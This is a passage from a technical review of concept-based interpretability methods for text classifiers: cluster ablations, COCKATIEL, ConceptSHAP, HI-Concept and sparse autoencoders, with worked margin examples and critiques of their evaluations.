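The gap between the last two columns is less decisive than it looks because random vectors are a weak control. Almost any vector built from real activations would probably have flipped more labels than the random ones did.

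After subtraction, both two-class models were right about half the time, as a model that gives every text the same answer would be if the classes were equally common. This suggests that the subtraction left the head with nearly the same input for every text. Subtracting a cluster's average from one of its vectors leaves only the small difference between the two, whether the cluster was about acting, plot or anything else.

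Suppose a classifier's final [CLS] vector has two coordinates, sentiment $s$ and praise for the acting $a$, and the margin is $2s-1$, so $a$ has no effect. One review has the coordinates (1.6, 1.1), and its cluster of positive reviews that praise the acting has the average (1.5, 1.0). Subtracting this average from the review's vector lowers the margin from 2.2 to −0.8 and flips the label. This change comes entirely from the sentiment coordinate, so the flip doesn't show that praise for the acting decided the prediction. If the average of all positive reviews is (1.5, 0.2), subtracting it gives the same margin of −0.8.

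A better ablation removes only what distinguishes the cluster from other texts with the same predicted label:

$$h' = h - (\mu_C - \mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the cluster's average [CLS] vector and $\mu_k$ is the average [CLS] vector of all training texts that the classifier assigns to class $k$. In the example, this subtracts (0, 0.8) and leaves the margin at 2.2, which correctly shows that praise for the acting had no effect. If the cluster contains unusually enthusiastic reviews, the difference will still include some general sentiment. Repeating the procedure with other clusters whose members have similar margins shows how much of the effect is specific to this cluster.

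The result for language inference fits this explanation. Durrani and colleagues found no clusters tied to the labels on MNLI, and subtracting the average of a mixed cluster would leave most of the label information intact. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the evidence in this task is spread over several concepts. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the high flip rates for sentiment and toxicity are poor evidence that the particular concepts mattered.

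### What people made of the explanations

In the human study, annotators found the clusters more helpful than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. Yu and colleagues averaged the annotators' ratings and found that the cluster helped annotators understand the prediction in 44 of 50 cases, including 17 of the 22 in which the classifier was wrong. The description helped in 17 of the 50 cases, only one of which was a wrong prediction, and it described the cluster accurately in 22 of the 50.

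However, the annotators knew the prediction, and a cluster of negative reviews will seem to explain a "negative" prediction whatever the classifier relied on. The 44 out of 50 therefore measures plausibility, and single-class clusters would score well on it.

Yu and colleagues also had annotators rank LACOAT against word scores from integrated gradients and against COCKATIEL, a factorisation method. On average, LACOAT ranked at least as high as both in 89% of cases. But that figure includes ties, and the annotators saw explanations from three layers for LACOAT and from only one layer for each of the other methods.

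A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps somebody predict what the classifier will do with a new text. *ConSim* (2025) automates this test by having a language model make the predictions, with and without explanations. Its classifiers include DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanations, presumably because it can often work out the right answer from the text alone.

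### COCKATIEL: factorising one class at a time

Clustering puts each vector in exactly one group, which doesn't suit a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows a text to contain several features in different amounts. They collect texts or excerpts that the classifier assigns to one class and put their activations into a matrix $A$, one row per excerpt. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

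$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^\top\|_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a feature's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how strongly the features are present in one excerpt. Since no entry can be negative, features can only add to each other, which tends to split activations into recognisable parts.

An advantage of working within one predicted class is that the features can't simply separate positive from negative, though they can still share a general positive component. Jourdan and colleagues described the three most important features for positive film reviews as "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and good comedies or family films. The first is close to repeating the label, but the other two are more informative.

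NMF also requires non-negative activations, but the usual RoBERTa head can produce negative ones. Jourdan and colleagues therefore added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after the head's dense layer. Anyone who wants to use NMF to explain an existing classifier with a standard head would have to change the head first, and would then be explaining a slightly different model.

To rank the features, the method multiplies each one's activation by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much the output varies. With $M_i$ for feature $i$'s random number, $M_{\sim i}$ for all the others and $Y$ for the output, the total Sobol index is

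$$S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the share of the variation that involves feature $i$, including its interactions with other features. If only a single matrix follows the layer, the index reduces to the feature's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. In the lukewarm review, where praise contributes +1.8, the plot complaint −1.2 and the genre +0.3, the indices would be 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. The complaint ranks second, but because the index has no sign, it doesn't show that the complaint counted against the prediction. The signed contributions should therefore appear next to the ranking.

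Jourdan and colleagues tested the method on two RoBERTa classifiers. One predicted whether a beer's overall score was above 3, without seeing ratings for appearance, aroma, palate or taste. People had marked the passages about each of these aspects in 994 reviews, and the best-matching features located those passages with an average F1 score of 47.0, compared with 40.9 for the best competing method. But Jourdan and colleagues chose the best-matching feature for each aspect using the same 994 reviews, which inflates the score. As they acknowledge, the test also measures only whether features matching the aspects are present, not whether those features affect the prediction.

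The other test, on film reviews, did measure the features' influence on the output. Removing features in order of their Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. Changing the removal order is a more demanding control than using a random vector, because every feature compared came from real activations of the same predicted class. The result supports the ranking, but not the names people gave the features.

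### ConceptSHAP: sharing out a completeness score

A list of features may describe a few aspects of the classifier well and leave out most of what it uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore score the whole set. They calculate how closely an activation matches each feature's direction and set low values to zero. A small neural network rebuilds the activation from these scores alone, and the rest of the classifier turns it into a prediction. The completeness score of a feature set $C$ is

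$$\eta(C)=\frac{\text{accuracy from the features}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the classifier}-\text{chance}}$$

The features are trained to make the completeness score high, with a further term that keeps them distinct from each other and close to real examples. Completeness here differs from the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns whether attribution scores add up to an output.

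ConceptSHAP then divides the score among the $m$ features using Shapley values:

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is how much feature $i$ adds to the completeness of a set $S$ of other features. For a convolutional network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy, four features reached a completeness of 0.97, so predictions from those four features alone were about 89% accurate.

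High completeness doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because in a two-class model a single feature that encodes the label would score 1. Completeness also doesn't distinguish influence from correlation. Suppose a label feature has a completeness of 1 on its own, a feature for praise of the acting has 0.4 on its own, and the two together have 1. ConceptSHAP assigns 0.8 to the label feature and 0.2 to the praise feature. The praise feature would receive 0.2 even if the classifier ignored it at this layer, because the network that rebuilds the activations can use any correlation between praise and the label.

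Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, propose comparing the features' output with the classifier's own output instead of with the correct labels. They treat k-means clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as versions of the same procedure, which encodes an activation as features and then reconstructs it. For a single-matrix head with weights $w$, the error in the margin has a simple upper limit:

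$$|m(\hat h)-m(h)|\le \|w\|\,\|\hat h-h\|$$

If $w$ has length 2 and the reconstruction differs from the activation by 0.3, the margin can be wrong by at most 0.6. A review with a margin of 0.7 will therefore keep its label. In experiments with an image classifier, the typical error at the final layer was about a quarter of the limit. The guarantee concerns the output, and as Kůr and colleagues stress, it doesn't show what the features mean.

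### HI-Concept: rewarding causal effect

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that features chosen for recovering predictions may merely correlate with them. Their method, HI-Concept, keeps ConceptSHAP's basic design but adds a penalty for inaccurate reconstruction and a reward for causal effect. Writing $P(x)$ for the class probabilities from the reconstructed activation and $P_{-i}(x)$ for the probabilities after setting feature $i$ to zero, the added causal term is

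$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}}=-\sum_i\sum_x\big|P_{-i}(x)-P(x)\big|$$

Training minimises this quantity, so it favours features whose removal changes the output a lot. Zhao and colleagues compared the method with others on two fine-tuned BERT classifiers, one for IMDB film reviews and one for AG-News articles on four topics. Each method produced ten features from the last layer. "Change" is the average change in recovery accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed one feature.

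| Method | IMDB: recovery accuracy | IMDB: change | AG-News: recovery accuracy | AG-News: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 98.7% | 1.6 | 86.8% | 7.2 |
| PCA | 96.7% | 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.8% | 0.06 | 93.5% | 4.4 |
| HI-Concept | 94.5% | 9.5 | 99.9% | 10.5 |

HI-Concept had by far the largest causal effect on IMDB, but also the lowest recovery accuracy of these four methods. On AG-News, it was ahead on both measures. Winning on causal effect is unsurprising for a method trained to increase it, so the more informative comparison is with HI-Concept minus the causal term. On AG-News that version had the same recovery accuracy, but removing a feature changed it by only 3.0 points. The causal term therefore did what it was designed to do. (Le Bail and colleagues later compared both ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept with sparse autoencoders.)

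The measured effect only approximates the effect on the classifier, because the method removes a feature from the reconstruction rather than from the original activation. A more serious problem is that the reward also favours features that repeat the label. Removing a general "positive" feature is likely to change the output far more than removing a feature for praise of the acting, since a review usually contains other evidence for the same label. Zhao and colleagues found that most last-layer features corresponded to a single class, and that five features had the largest average effect on AG-News, which has four classes. One feature's keywords included "NBA", "football" and "baseball", so it was essentially the "Sports" label. Another, with "stocks", "oil" and "dollar", was more useful because it was narrower than a class.

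Four annotators chose the words they considered most responsible for the label in each of 100 news articles. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept's explanations are therefore more plausible, but annotators can't know from reading an article which words the classifier relied on.

### Practical choices

The number of features should be well above the number of classes, or the features may capture only the labels. It can also be too high, as when HI-Concept worked with 10 features on AG-News but failed to learn with 50 or 100. LACOAT uses hundreds of clusters because it separates individual words and their contexts. For NMF, Jourdan and colleagues got similar average F1 scores on the beer reviews with 10 and 20 features. A sensible approach is to increase the number until recovery accuracy levels off, then check whether the extra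 features have distinct meanings.

If the label still dominates, subtracting each predicted class's average vector before clustering helps, as does factorising each class separately. The explanation should then include the general label direction as a separate item, because that direction may account for most of the margin.

LACOAT needs at least about 1,000 texts. Yu and colleagues found that the clusters were sparse and incoherent with fewer. Large datasets are also a problem because the clustering stores the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes about 20 GB for 100,000 vectors and 2,000 GB for a million. Yu and colleagues reduced the number of vectors by dropping words that occurred fewer than five times and sampling 20 occurrences of each remaining word. This is reasonable for finding the different uses of a word, but cluster sizes then don't reflect how common a feature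 is. K-means needs less memory, though it works best when clusters are roughly round.

Token-level features show where in the text the evidence is and are the natural choice for middle layers. In HI-Concept, removing them at layers 3, 6 and 9 changed the output by about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.058 for [CLS] features at layer 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger effect to the finer control that tokens allow, but removing a feature from many tokens may also remove more information. The effect of [CLS] features on the margin is easier to calculate.

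As a compromise, COCKATIEL runs sentences or clauses through the classifier separately. Jourdan and colleagues advise against excerpts of one or two words because their meaning is too vague. Even a full sentence may be out of distribution for a classifier trained on long reviews, so features found this way need checking on complete texts.

None of these methods takes much compute compared with training a model. On an older consumer graphics card, HI-Concept took just under 4 minutes for IMDB and 37 minutes for AG-News, and k-means took less than a minute for either. Changing the number of features in COCKATIEL takes a few minutes, and its code works with Hugging Face models, according to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024). LACOAT is slower for each prediction because Yu and colleagues used 500 steps for integrated gradients, each requiring a forward and a backward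 pass through the network.

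## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of features and represent each activation with a few of them, whereas factorisation usually finds ten or twenty features for a whole class.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $a$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

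$$a=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=c+Da$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions $d_j$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Suppose the encoder's raw outputs for the lukewarm review are 2.1 for praise of the acting, 1.4 for the plot complaint and 0.4 for the thriller genre. With $K=2$, TopK sets the genre feature to zero, and its effect on the margin becomes part of the error term, so we can no longer attribute it to that feature. $K$ is also the same for every text, so even a bland review keeps $K$ features, some of which may be noise.

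Le Bail and colleagues train with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\|h-\mu\|^2}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the fraction of the variance left unexplained, where $\mu$ is the average activation in the training batch. The auxiliary term helps prevent dead features, which no longer activate for any text. It is needed because only the features that TopK selects affect the reconstruction, so a feature that is never selected gets no gradient from the first term.

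Instead of using TopK, older autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations, which makes every activation too small. For a single feature of true strength $s$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, the activation $a$ that minimises $(s-a)^2+\lambda a$ is $s-\lambda/2$. If $s$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the activation is 1.8, and the feature's calculated contribution to the margin is 10% too low. TopK avoids this shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes further variants, including BatchTopK, which shares a quota across a batch so that some texts can have more active features than others.

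The basic loss does not depend on the classifier's output, so the autoencoder may leave out a feature with little variance even if that feature determines the label. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) makes the related point that two autoencoders with equal reconstruction error and sparsity can differ in what information a linear probe can recover from them.

### Choices particular to a classifier

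In the last layer of BERT or RoBERTa, only the [CLS] vector reaches the classification head, so an autoencoder for that layer can be trained on [CLS] vectors alone. In the middle layers, much of the evidence is still in the vectors for individual words, and an autoencoder trained only on [CLS] vectors would miss it.

Training on all tokens also provides far more data. The AG-News training set has 120,000 articles averaging 38 words each. If 8 of 6,144 features are active on each word, the average feature is active on about 5,900 words. A set of 12,000 tweets provides only 12,000 [CLS] vectors. With 10 of 1,536 features active on each, the average feature is active on 78 tweets, which is little evidence of what it represents.

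A classifier that averages its token vectors, as ModernBERT can, allows both views at once. Averaging the decomposition over a text's $T$ tokens gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t h_t=c+\sum_j\Big(\frac1T\sum_t a_{j,t}\Big)d_j+\frac1T\sum_t e_t$$

so a feature's activation in the averaged vector is simply its average over the tokens. A single autoencoder trained on tokens can therefore describe the averaged vector and also show which positions each feature came from.

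The texts used to train an autoencoder also matter. Dugan and colleagues compared general and task-specific autoencoders on the original Gemma 2 2B, using their features to detect machine-written text. When they kept only features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activations well, the F1 score on one set of unfamiliar texts was 80.9 with Google's general-purpose autoencoders and 92.2 after further training of those autoencoders on text from the task. Without this filter, the scores were 88.9 and 92.2. The general autoencoders apparently had useful features, but many of them were hard to describe. This is a good reason to train on the task's own texts when people are supposed to read the explanation.

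Sparse autoencoders have no standard size. Kerrigan and colleagues used eight times as many features as dimensions, and Le Bail and colleagues used twice as many. Marmello trained autoencoders with 12,288 features for two RoBERTa classifiers.

The choice of $K$ can greatly affect how many of the true features a TopK autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which the autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them at $K=20$ but only 23.4% at $K=50$. Real activations come without a list of true features, so we can't check $K$ this way on BERT. A larger $K$ will nearly always improve the reconstruction, so it helps to compare several values on recovery accuracy, changes in the margin and the features themselves.

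Padding should be left out when training and evaluating the autoencoder. Software adds [PAD] tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. A 50-token article extended to 128 tokens is 61% padding. The other tokens don't attend to these positions, so padding can't affect a [CLS] classifier's prediction. But it can take up features, and if its vectors are easy to reconstruct, the average error will be lower than the error on real words. Kerrigan and colleagues list ignoring padding as a possible improvement to their own analysis.

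### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to concentrate on features that matter for the label. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

For the second term, a small linear classifier takes only a reserved block of features as input and learns to predict the label that the original model chose. Using the model's labels instead of human ones encourages the autoencoder to keep the features behind the model's mistakes. The features outside the block help with reconstruction during training, but Le Bail and colleagues set them to zero when evaluating the method.

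The third term discourages features from being active too often. In each batch of $B$ texts, a feature can be active without penalty on the $\gamma B$ texts that activate it most strongly. If $I_j$ is that set of texts for feature $j$, the penalty adds up its activations on all the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_j\sum_{i\notin I_j}|a_{i,j}|$$

Le Bail and colleagues used batches of 500 texts and set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so each feature can be active on up to 50 texts per batch without penalty. A feature active on 80 texts is penalized for its 30 weakest activations. They added this term because the plain autoencoder learned features that were active on a large share of the texts, which they blame on repeated passes over small datasets. Training used 10 million vectors, or about 83 passes over AG-News and 833 over a set of 12,000 tweets.

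The comparison used AG-News, IMDB film reviews and two tweet datasets, one for offensive language and one for sentiment. Each method was set to find 20 features in the final encoder layer. The table gives averages over the four datasets for BERT-base and DeBERTa-v3-large. Flips are conditional, meaning they are measured only on texts in which the removed feature was active.

| Method | BERT: recovery | BERT: flips | BERT: coherence | DeBERTa: recovery | DeBERTa: flips | DeBERTa: coherence |
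|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.014 | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.007 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.246 | 98.0% | 0.5% | 0.214 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.180 | 99.7% | 33.8% | 0.203 |
| Plain TopK autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.314 | 98.5% | 3.4% | 0.259 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.451 | 98.4% | 14.0% | 0.352 |

Independent component analysis is an older technique that splits a signal into statistically independent parts. The coherence score uses a separate sentence encoder to measure the similarity between texts that activate the same feature. It is expressed in standard deviations, and a score of 0 means that these texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset.

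ClassifSAE is also quick to train. On AG-News with one A100 graphics card, it took 2 min 34 s for BERT and 2 min 54 s for DeBERTa. HI-Concept took 10 min 56 s and 11 min 50 s, and ConceptSHAP took 9 min 10 s and 9 min 50 s. ClassifSAE needs only stored activations and predicted labels, while the other two have to run the rest of the classifier during training. For models this small, a difference of seven to nine minutes shouldn't determine which method to use.

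### Influence against coherence

Removing HI-Concept's features flips about three times as many BERT labels as removing ClassifSAE's, but ClassifSAE's features are much more coherent. This trade-off makes sense because HI-Concept's reward for causal effect favours features that repeat the label, and texts with the same label can be about very different things. On AG-News with DeBERTa, many of HI-Concept's features were probably close to duplicates of the label, since removing one flipped 81% of the labels on average.

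The number of active features also affects the flip rates. For BERT, a ClassifSAE feature was active in 9.5% of texts on average, so about 2 of the 20 features were active per text, compared with about 4 for the plain autoencoder. When fewer features are active, each one accounts for more of the evidence, which may explain part of ClassifSAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder.

Redundancy may explain another part of the low flip rate for plain autoencoders. In Pythia-1B, a generative model, Le Bail and colleagues removed increasing numbers of features from a group associated with one class. Removing the plain autoencoder's features had less effect at first, but the difference disappeared once the whole group was gone. The features mattered jointly, even though removing any one of them had little effect. The low flip rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that plain autoencoders miss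 the important information.

The results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For BERT on offensive tweets, ClassifSAE flipped 10.3% of labels and HI-Concept 1.7%, the reverse of the overall ranking. On IMDB, HI-Concept flipped 38.5% and ClassifSAE 4.8%.

Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE's features were more coherent for every combination of model and task, but their IMDB results contradict this. Before standardisation, the scores for BERT were 0.3045 for ClassifSAE, 0.3068 for HI-Concept and 0.3096 for the plain autoencoder. All the methods scored within about 0.01 of each other, and every result comes from a single random seed, so this ranking could easily be noise. Either way, the benchmark gives no good reason to expect ClassifSAE to find more coherent features in a BERT film-review classifier.

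The coherence score may also be biased towards features for subject matter. A sentence encoder will produce similar embeddings for two articles about basketball, but it may not for a sarcastic review of a comedy and a sarcastic review of a war film. A feature for sarcasm could therefore get a low score even if it activated only on sarcastic text.

### Does training on labels find features or build them?

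An autoencoder trained to copy labels might learn combinations of features that the classifier never uses as a unit. Suppose a film-review classifier's final [CLS] vector stores sentiment in one coordinate, $s$, which is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. Other coordinates store the film's genre, which is one of five equally common genres. The margin is $2s-1$, so genre has no effect on it.

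ClassifSAE penalizes features that are active on more than 10% of the texts. If half of the reviews are positive, a single "positive" feature would exceed that limit. The autoencoder can avoid the penalty by learning "positive comedy", "positive thriller" and so on, each active on 10% of the texts. These features would score very well, even though the classifier's prediction never depended on the combination of sentiment and genre. Removing "positive comedy" from a review removes the sentiment along with the genre, so it flips the label every time. The feature is also coherent, because reviews of comedies resemble each other.

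Replacing "positive comedy" with "positive thriller" at the same strength would expose the problem, because the margin would stay at 1. Training a plain autoencoder on the same activations is another useful check. A feature that appears in both autoencoders is less likely to be caused by the extra loss terms, although a plain autoencoder can also merge features if $K$ is too low.

ClassifSAE's features come from the classifier's own activations, and their measured effects on the output are real. Le Bail and colleagues also show features for distinct subtopics within a class, though their examples come from GPT-J, another generative model. This evidence supports calling the features influential directions, but it doesn't establish that they are the units in which the classifier stores information. The loss is also a reason for caution, since it gives copying the label a weight of 1 and reconstruction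 only 0.01.

The same question applies to other recent methods. *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) adds a label loss to existing autoencoders, including some for Gemma 2, so that a probe on the features performs more like a probe on the raw activations. *ClasSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that ties features to classes, but its reconstruction is somewhat worse. In both cases, better classification shows that the new features are better predictors. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them.

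### Exploring a news classifier with SAEfarer

Kerrigan and colleagues instead trained a plain autoencoder on token activations for SAEfarer, their tool for exploring classifiers, and used the labels only afterwards, to sort the features. Their BERT classifier assigns AG-News articles to "World", "Sports", "Business" or "Sci/Tech". An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does. Each token activates 8 of the 6,144 features, so a 50-token article can activate up to 400.

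Nobody can read through thousands of features, so SAEfarer makes a confusion matrix for each one. The matrix counts the articles that activate the feature by their predicted and true labels. The user picks a combination of labels, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles that match it. Suppose a feature for company earnings is active in 200 articles. The model labels 160 of them "Business", but 24 of those are really "Sci/Tech". The feature scores 80% in a ranking for "Business" predictions and 12% in a ranking for "Sci/Tech" articles mislabeled as "Business". A feature active in only 8 articles would rank above it for this error if just one of them were mislabeled this way, since one in 8 is 12.5%. It therefore makes sense to filter out rare features first.

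Many of the features are easy to recognise. One responds to the first number in a sports score, another to Nintendo's Wii and DS consoles, and another to discussion of hostages. But weak activations are often less specific than strong ones. A feature that responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle also responds weakly to "shuttled" in an article that isn't about space, and one for nuclear weapons responds weakly to international conflict in general. The rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, so a feature's position may depend partly on articles that don't fit its description.

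Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear, and their usability scores averaged 79 out of 100, which corresponds to "Good". They also found several things lacking:

- The examples show only a few words around the strongest activation. Without the full article, the students could not always tell whether the model or the human label was wrong.
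- Pasting one of these snippets into the tool's test box could give different activations, because the surrounding text was missing.
- Most of the students wanted to see all the features that were active in a given text. This is also what someone needs to explain a single prediction.
- Some features had no clear meaning. One student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

As Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, the rankings show only correlation, because the tool never changes a feature to see what happens. One could test whether a feature linked to "Sci/Tech" articles being labelled "Business" causes the error by removing it from the misclassified articles and measuring the change in the margin between the two classes. Adding the average change to the feature table would let SAEfarer's users study influence as well.

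### Security classifiers and text detectors

Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to models fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. They note that security tasks typically use smaller models than most autoencoder research does. Their conclusion is more cautious than Marmello's, as they report meaningful explanations but also critical challenges that must be solved before the method is useful in security work.

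The text-detector study by Dugan and colleagues is the most thorough of the recent applications, but its detector is built on Gemma, a generative model, rather than a BERT-style encoder. They checked that this detector outperformed a RoBERTa baseline on the same task, but did not train autoencoders on RoBERTa. Their results are therefore evidence about the general method and may not carry over to encoders.

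The procedure trains autoencoders at four layers and takes each feature's highest activation in a document. A language model describes each feature from example texts, then uses the description to predict how strongly other documents activate the feature. The procedure keeps only features for which the correlation between predicted and actual activations is above a threshold, such as 0.7. A linear classifier on these features then serves as the new detector.

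To test the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. They compared the change in the new detector's score with the importance it had assigned to the feature. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a broader mix of texts. The rewriting also changed features that were supposed to stay the same, so the weaker correlations don't necessarily mean that the descriptions were wrong.

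The peer-review detectors were almost perfect, and the features help to explain why. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. A small change in the prompt might remove this formatting quirk, which matters to people deciding whether to trust the detector.

Descriptions can still be misleading after such filtering. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the dataset, the description will probably be just "the word Tom", and it will pass every test on that dataset. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions they examined were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Testing a description on new texts that almost fit it is a good way to find these cases.

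### General objections to sparse autoencoders

The most familiar objection to sparse autoencoders is that their reconstructions contain errors. The usual remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend, is to keep the error term when editing features. Le Bail and colleagues tested part of this objection on encoders by measuring recovery accuracy, the share of the classifier's labels that reconstruction preserves. For BERT with the plain autoencoder, it was 99.0% on IMDB but only 93.9% on tweet sentiment. Reconstruction alone therefore changed about 6% of the tweet labels, the same share that changed when an average feature was removed from the texts where it was active.

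Results can also depend on the random seed, because training starts from random weights and different solutions may reconstruct the activations about equally well. Researchers usually respond by training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur, matching them by how similar their directions are and how similarly they activate on the same texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that recurrence does not prove that a feature's description is correct. Le Bail and colleagues used one seed throughout, so their encoder results don't measure how often features recur.

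A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. "Praise for the acting" could become "praise for the lead" and "praise for the supporting cast", and each would get only part of the credit. In another effect, called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A sport feature might be inactive on football articles because a football feature already covers them, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is missing.

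Removing related features as a group solves most of the problem of assigning credit, since the group's total effect should depend less on how finely the autoencoder divides it. Le Bail and colleagues varied the autoencoder's size only for Pythia-1B, where their method remained competitive at 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features. Marmello compared several sizes and layers on RoBERTa, in part by the share of features whose average activation exceeded a threshold. That share measures how many features are in use, but not whether they keep their meaning when the size changes.

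Another problem is that autoencoder features may not outperform simple baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on the raw activations. According to Dugan and colleagues, this line of work shows that the features do as well as the raw activations but no better. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, since its classifiers based on Gemma 2 features outperformed both raw activations and word counts. But according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, its raw-activation baseline used only the last token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a stronger baseline that combined all the tokens reduced the autoencoder's advantage. The choice of baseline may therefore explain some of the disagreement, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

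Sparse autoencoders are meant to explain predictions, so only matching a baseline on accuracy is not a serious weakness. It is fairer to compare them with other methods that, unlike probes, find features without concept labels, as Le Bail and colleagues did on encoders. For BERT, the plain autoencoder's flip rate of 2.0% was no better than the 2.5% for independent component analysis, but its features were far more coherent. The plain autoencoder therefore helps find features that people can understand, but the case that autoencoder features have more influence on predictions depends on ClassifSAE's extra training.

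Finally, an autoencoder can find features that look interpretable even in an untrained model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which models with randomised weights received interpretability scores similar to those of trained models in several settings. Some of the apparent meaning must come from the text itself, because even random weights give the same word similar activations each time. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the classifier would show which results depend on training. Neither Le Bail and colleagues nor Kerrigan and colleagues report doing this for their BERT models, although it would add only a few minutes of computing with an autoencoder as small as ClassifSAE.

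## Linking features to words and testing the result by masking

A feature's description summarises many texts, but explaining one prediction also means showing which words activated the feature in that text. Any method that scores words for a class can do this, because it works on any number that the network calculates from the words. The activation of the feature "praise for the acting" is such a number, as is the score for the class "positive".

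Scoring each word's effect on individual features can also reveal effects that cancel out in the class score. Suppose that "but" in "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" raises the margin by 0.4 by strengthening the praise feature, and lowers it by 0.4 by strengthening the plot-complaint feature. Its attribution score for the class is zero, while its scores for the two features show both effects.

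### Three ways to score words

Integrated gradients needs only small changes to work for a feature:

1. Choose a feature, a layer and a token position where the feature is active, such as praise for the acting at "superb" in layer 7.
2. Take the autoencoder's raw output for that feature, before TopK sets the weaker features to zero. Call this number the reading, $r$.
3. Choose a baseline, which is a set of embeddings $u'$ that stands for a text without information.
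4. Move from the baseline to the real embeddings $u$ in $m$ equal steps. At each step, run the first seven layers and calculate the gradient of the reading. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i=(u_i-u'_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{u_i}\,r\Big(u'+\tfrac{k}{m}(u-u')\Big)$$

5. Add up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. Then check that all the scores together equal the reading for the text minus the reading for the baseline.

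Using the raw output matters because TopK makes the activation jump. Suppose a feature's raw output rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path, and TopK keeps the feature only once that output exceeds 1.5. The activation after TopK stays at zero for the first three quarters of the path, jumps to 1.5 and then rises to 2. The gradients don't capture the jump, so word scores computed from this activation would add up to 0.5 instead of 2.

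If the feature belongs to the final [CLS] vector and the head is a single matrix, we can multiply each word's score by the feature's effect per unit of activation to get the word's contribution to the margin. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the margin and the feature has an activation of 2, of which "superb" accounts for 1.3, "acting" for 0.5 and the other words for 0.2. The feature's contribution of 1.2 then splits into 0.78, 0.30 and 0.12. For a feature in an earlier layer, we could divide its measured effect in the same proportions, but the split would be a convention rather than a measurement.

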